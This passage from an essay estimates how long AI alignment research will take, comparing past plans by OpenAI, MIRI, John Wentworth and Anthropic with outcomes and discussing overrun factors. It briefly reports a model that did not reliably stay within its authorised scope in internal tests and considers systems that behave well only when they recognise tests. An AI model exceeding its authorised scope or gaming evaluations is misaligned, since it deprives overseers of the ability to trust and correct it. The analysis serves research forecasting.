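Her estimate of 40 years for the whole field is harder to correct. The way people enter and leave the field has probably made such estimates too long, and caution about sounding complacent may have lengthened them further. Steps that nobody has thought of yet would make them too short, and the size of neither error is known. Her estimate should therefore keep its median but get a wider range, with more probability on both 15 years and 100. But if she reached 40 by adding up what the leaders of several agendas say they need, the total is built from plans, and the usual overrun applies to it.

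A worried researcher's belief that advanced AI will probably end in disaster is a probability, so it has no overrun factor. If part of it rests on her estimate that the field needs 40 years, she should recalculate it with the wider range. The rest depends on things such as whether governments would slow AI development, which the history of late projects doesn't help predict.

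## How estimates made within alignment research have fared

The evidence for raising the estimates in researchers' plans and widening their outside judgements has so far come from other kinds of work. Alignment has a short record of its own. Most of its estimates either give no date or name a result that nobody could check, but a few plans can be compared with what happened.

### Plans and their deadlines

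OpenAI's four-year deadline falls in July 2027, but the company dissolved the team it had created to meet the goal in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left. OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. The plan was to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a vast scale. Someone at OpenAI could still do that by the deadline, so the forecast hasn't failed yet, although the arrangements behind it have. An overrun factor can't describe this outcome, just as it can't describe other cancelled projects.

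In 2017, MIRI moved most of its effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions, apparently without announcing a date for results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports less concrete progress than expected. MIRI (2020) also published a statement by its director, Nate Soares, that the work had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main effort there. Both men were among the most pessimistic people in the field, yet they had expected more from their own programme than it delivered. This fits the idea that people lead an agenda because it looks promising to them.

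John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has left a much better record, because he has published his plan and a yearly report on it since 2021. He thinks the main obstacle is that researchers don't understand some basic ideas, above all abstraction. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its energy, volume and number of molecules are enough to predict nearly everything predictable about it. Wentworth wants a general theory of such summaries, so that researchers can find the concepts inside an AI and point the AI at the right ones.

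In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) gave his approach a better than even chance of working before AGI, which he expected in 10 to 15 years. He thought a workable paradigm, meaning an agreed set of questions and tools, was about five years away. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

Wentworth deliberately corrected for the planning fallacy. If AGI suddenly looked close, he expected to need less than 12 months to put something together from existing knowledge, but he allowed 18 to 24. His first yearly update, *The Plan* (2022), reported that his gut estimate for the whole plan had been eight years, with about three for the theory and five for making it work in practice. He had given a longer public estimate to allow for bad surprises. If that estimate was 10 to 15 years, he had raised his own figure by a factor of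 1.25 to 1.9, which is about the increase that the project data support.

The algorithms were not ready in 2022. One attempt, on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed, though a smaller experiment on an image-generating network went well. Wentworth had spent much of the year attending conferences and training newcomers. He still judged the eight-year plan on schedule or slightly ahead, because the theory had gone faster than he expected. He warned that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality.

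Two years later he was less hopeful. He and a colleague had spent three or four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. The editor didn't work well, and they learned little from the attempt. *The Plan* (2024) reports that he had largely given up hope of the field agreeing on a paradigm, and that his estimate of the chance of a good outcome had fallen below 50%. He and his colleague estimated they would need to become three or four times as productive to be on track.

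If "on track" meant finishing in the five years left of the original eight, the rest would take 15 to 20 years at their actual pace, for a total of 18 to 23. That is 2.3 to 2.9 times the gut estimate, and longer than Wentworth's raised estimate. This is only his forecast of his own delay, and he thought a threefold speedup was plausible because working with his colleague had already given him one. But on these figures, the usual correction for a late project would have been too small. A year later, in *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) described the search for the next big theoretical step as wide open, and one reader doubted that his progress matched his stated hopes.

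The goal also changed. In 2021 Wentworth wanted an AI that learns human values and pursues them. By the end of 2022 he wanted to look inside AI systems first and then choose whichever target their concepts could express, such as human values or a willingness to accept correction. This may well be an improvement, but building an AI that accepts correction could complete the new plan without completing the old one.

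The other prominent deadline is Anthropic's. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, should reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on AI safety, judges that none of the ambitious technical agendas, including the most detailed kind of interpretability, has been a massive success. That is a bad sign for Anthropic's deadline, although a method could detect most problems without explaining a whole network.

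| Plan | Promised result | Due | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | Progress on new research directions | No date | Abandoned in 2020 |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Algorithms for abstraction | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| Wentworth, 2021 | A workable paradigm | About the end of 2026 | Not yet due, hope of a field-wide one largely given up |
| Wentworth, gut estimate from 2021 | The whole plan | About the end of 2029 | Not yet due, goal redefined, behind schedule by his own 2024 estimate |
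| OpenAI, 2023 | The core technical challenges | July 2027 | Not yet due, team dissolved |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Interpretability that detects most problems | 2027 | Not yet due |

Only one of these deadlines has passed, so nobody can calculate a typical overrun factor from them. None of the plans has finished early, and the three whose progress is known have all gone worse than their leaders hoped. This modestly supports raising estimates, but the evidence comes from a handful of groups whose plans people remember partly because they were ambitious.

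The good surprises have come from less ambitious work. In a later part of the same retrospective, *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that improvised methods, tested on whatever models exist, have kept working on more capable models than some people expected. A forecaster who had only lengthened the time estimate for each plan would have missed this progress, because it came from methods that many of the planners had regarded as a stopgap.

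### Where events have tested the pessimists

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* makes 43 points but gives few dates, so it is harder to check than Wentworth's plan. In spring 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong who isn't an alignment researcher reread it and compared its points with current models wherever they seemed to apply. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list, but thought that four years of AI progress had fit the views of Paul Christiano, who wrote a partly critical reply in 2022, better than Yudkowsky's.

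Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained to solve the problems we want solved will readily become able to solve problems we would rather it couldn't. The reviewer called this wrong in practice, because companies spend billions on training models for particular tasks, and the models improve at those tasks much faster than at others. If so, developers could train a model to spot cheating by other models without making it equally good at seizing power. A critic answered that programming, the skill companies train hardest, is one that safety researchers would rather AI lacked. The critic also thought models are much worse at the conceptual work alignment needs, because that work is hard to score.

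The reviewer also pointed out that today's AI agents follow amended instructions without resisting, and that the sudden leap in ability that Yudkowsky associated with many of the dangers hasn't come. Christiano had expected developers to train models on many short tasks and use them alongside people, which is roughly what happened. Others replied that Christiano had made mistakes too, and had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In that case Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, had been closer about the speed of AI progress.

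The main disagreement was over whether present models can test the claims in *AGI Ruin* at all. Yudkowsky usually answers such criticism by saying that his claims are about much more powerful systems, and that someone can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The reviewer objected that the argument then depends mostly on vague words like "powerful". One reader defended Yudkowsky by suggesting that danger may stay near zero while ability rises steadily, then climb quickly past some threshold, so a slightly better model could be dangerous even if the one before it was harmless.

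Good behaviour so far should therefore change some pessimists' minds much more than others'. Suppose a pessimist is 80% sure that alignment is very hard, and thinks there is a 90% chance that models would behave this well at this stage if it is hard and a 95% chance if it is easy. Their good behaviour should lower her 80% only to 79%. If she had put the chance in the hard case at just 40%, she should go down to 63%. A pessimist who expects trouble only later should barely change her estimate when there is none early on, but she can't count its absence as support for her view either.

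At least one of Yudkowsky's forecasts about alignment research will soon be due. The question is whether, by the end of 2026, researchers will understand any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to a commenter on the review, Yudkowsky bet the probability down to 25% on a prediction market in 2022. A "no" could mean that researchers understood too little or that the patterns were already familiar.

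Some researchers have become much more hopeful, and Transformer gives two main reasons. The first is that language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing, seem to pick up a good understanding of human values from it. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever be made to understand those values, because the most promising systems then learned by trial and error in simulations. The second reason is that progress has been gradual. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because new models cost so much and improve so slowly during training that no single one gains a decisive advantage. If he is right, the very long estimates that assume no retries don't apply to the problem developers face.

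David Dalrymple's change of mind is striking even by comparison. He now puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5–8% assuming no further progress on alignment, which implies at least a 92% chance of avoiding it with no more alignment research. His implied median for the remaining effort needed to avoid extinction is therefore zero, though avoiding extinction is a lower standard than solving alignment.

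The doubts in the same article are mostly about systems that nobody has built. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, found that basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but he still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that supervising such systems is the crucial untested problem. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible, but says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and won't do so without regulation. Raising or widening estimates of the effort required would not address his doubt, which is about whether anyone will do the work.

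Dalrymple became far more hopeful about a year after Wentworth reported becoming less hopeful. The two were estimating different things, and they aren't a fair sample of the field because Transformer chose people who had changed their minds dramatically. Even so, informed researchers who could watch the same models changed their views greatly in opposite directions, which is a good reason to distrust a narrow range from either of them.

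### Ten repaired failures and a shelved model

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems carrying out research on their own had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. This is direct evidence that AI can do some alignment work, which OpenAI's 2023 plan had assumed. But ten is a small sample. Even if the ten were typical of all known failures, a true success rate as low as 74% would produce ten successes in a row about one time in twenty. The result also can't show how many failures remain unnoticed, because people have to notice a failure before they can target it. Mitigating a failure in one model is also a weaker result than preventing it in a more capable successor.

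Commenters on *AGI Ruin* had already discussed this kind of work. One thought that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated work on making AI more capable, partly because safety experiments often need less computing power, so researchers can try more of them. The critic who doubted that models can do conceptual research replied that this research wasn't a central example of the work needed to align superintelligence.

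In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that one leading developer's methods weren't ready in time for its next model. It also weakens the LessWrong reviewer's case, made some months earlier, that nothing in practical use corresponds to the old worries about control.

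One shelved model doesn't show that the fault is hard to fix, or that each more capable model will behave worse than the last. OpenAI caught the problem in testing and was able to give up its target date, so it could try again. Neither result covers the harder case of a system that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. Both are compatible with a future in which AI repairs known failures quickly while each new model brings unfamiliar ones. In that future, the remaining work could stay the same size for years and then suddenly shrink or grow.

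### What AI labour does to an overrun factor

If a team of ten people takes 1.5 times as long as planned, it usually also uses 1.5 times as much labour. This relationship doesn't hold when AI systems do the research, because developers can run more copies at any time. Suppose someone estimates that alignment needs 50,000 researcher-years spread over 20 calendar years, but AI systems do the equivalent of 500,000 researcher-years, most of it on dead ends, and finish in five years. The overrun factor is 10 for labour and 0.25 for time.

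Running more copies of an AI can't speed up every part of alignment research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* relays Soares's point that some necessary parts may be very hard to hurry, even if others go much faster. Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

Suppose a plan would need 15 years of human work, but AI can do 12 of those years' work 50 times as fast. People still need three years to judge the results and decide what to try next. The AI's part shrinks to about three months, and the whole plan to 3.2 years. A twofold underestimate of the human work would then delay the plan more than a tenfold underestimate of the AI's work. The first would bring the total to 6.2 years, 1.9 times the estimate, and the second to 5.4 years, 1.7 times the estimate.

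An overrun factor from human teams can reasonably apply to the three human years, so a forecaster should raise that part of the estimate by the usual factor. There is no comparable record for the AI's part, or for how much work AI will take over, so the range for the total should be much wider.

AI can also bring the deadline closer. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), many safety researchers in 2024 planned to control AI systems well enough to make research two or three times as productive. If AI speeds up alignment and the development of more powerful AI equally, the chance of finishing in time doesn't change. But the chance falls if alignment research goes twice as fast and AI development three times as fast. For the optimist from the earlier example, with five years of work and a ten-year deadline, it would fall from 84% to 66%, the same as with an overrun of 1.5, even though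 he estimated the work correctly.

If the speedups were reversed, the chance for the pessimist with 40 years of work would rise from 2.4% to about 8%. So the effect of AI labour depends less on how much research it can do than on which kind it speeds up most, which a single overrun factor leaves out.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and spoke of gaining "an extra year or two". If this was an estimate, it implies that AI developers need one or two more years than they have. But he may have chosen the figure because it was the longest delay he thought companies and governments would accept, in which case it reflects politics more than the amount of work left.

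AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, another recent proposal, calls for much more time. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, in a scenario where it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra time as a cautious decade for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible, so alignment alone might not need all ten years.

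The ratio introduced at the start makes the two proposals comparable. It divides the time a cautious world would take by the time until somebody builds the system anyway. Counting from 2026 and taking 2030 as the default date for both, Amodei's delay gives a ratio of 1.25 to 1.5, and the delay to 2040 gives 3.5. If Amodei expects such systems before 2030, his ratio is higher.

An overrun would affect these requests more than it seems. If the default date is four years away, a request for an extra year or two implies that the work needs five or six years in total. If that total is a plan and the work overruns by the usual factor of 1.5, it will take 7.5 to 9 years. The default date doesn't move, so the delay would have to be 3.5 to 5 years instead of one or two.
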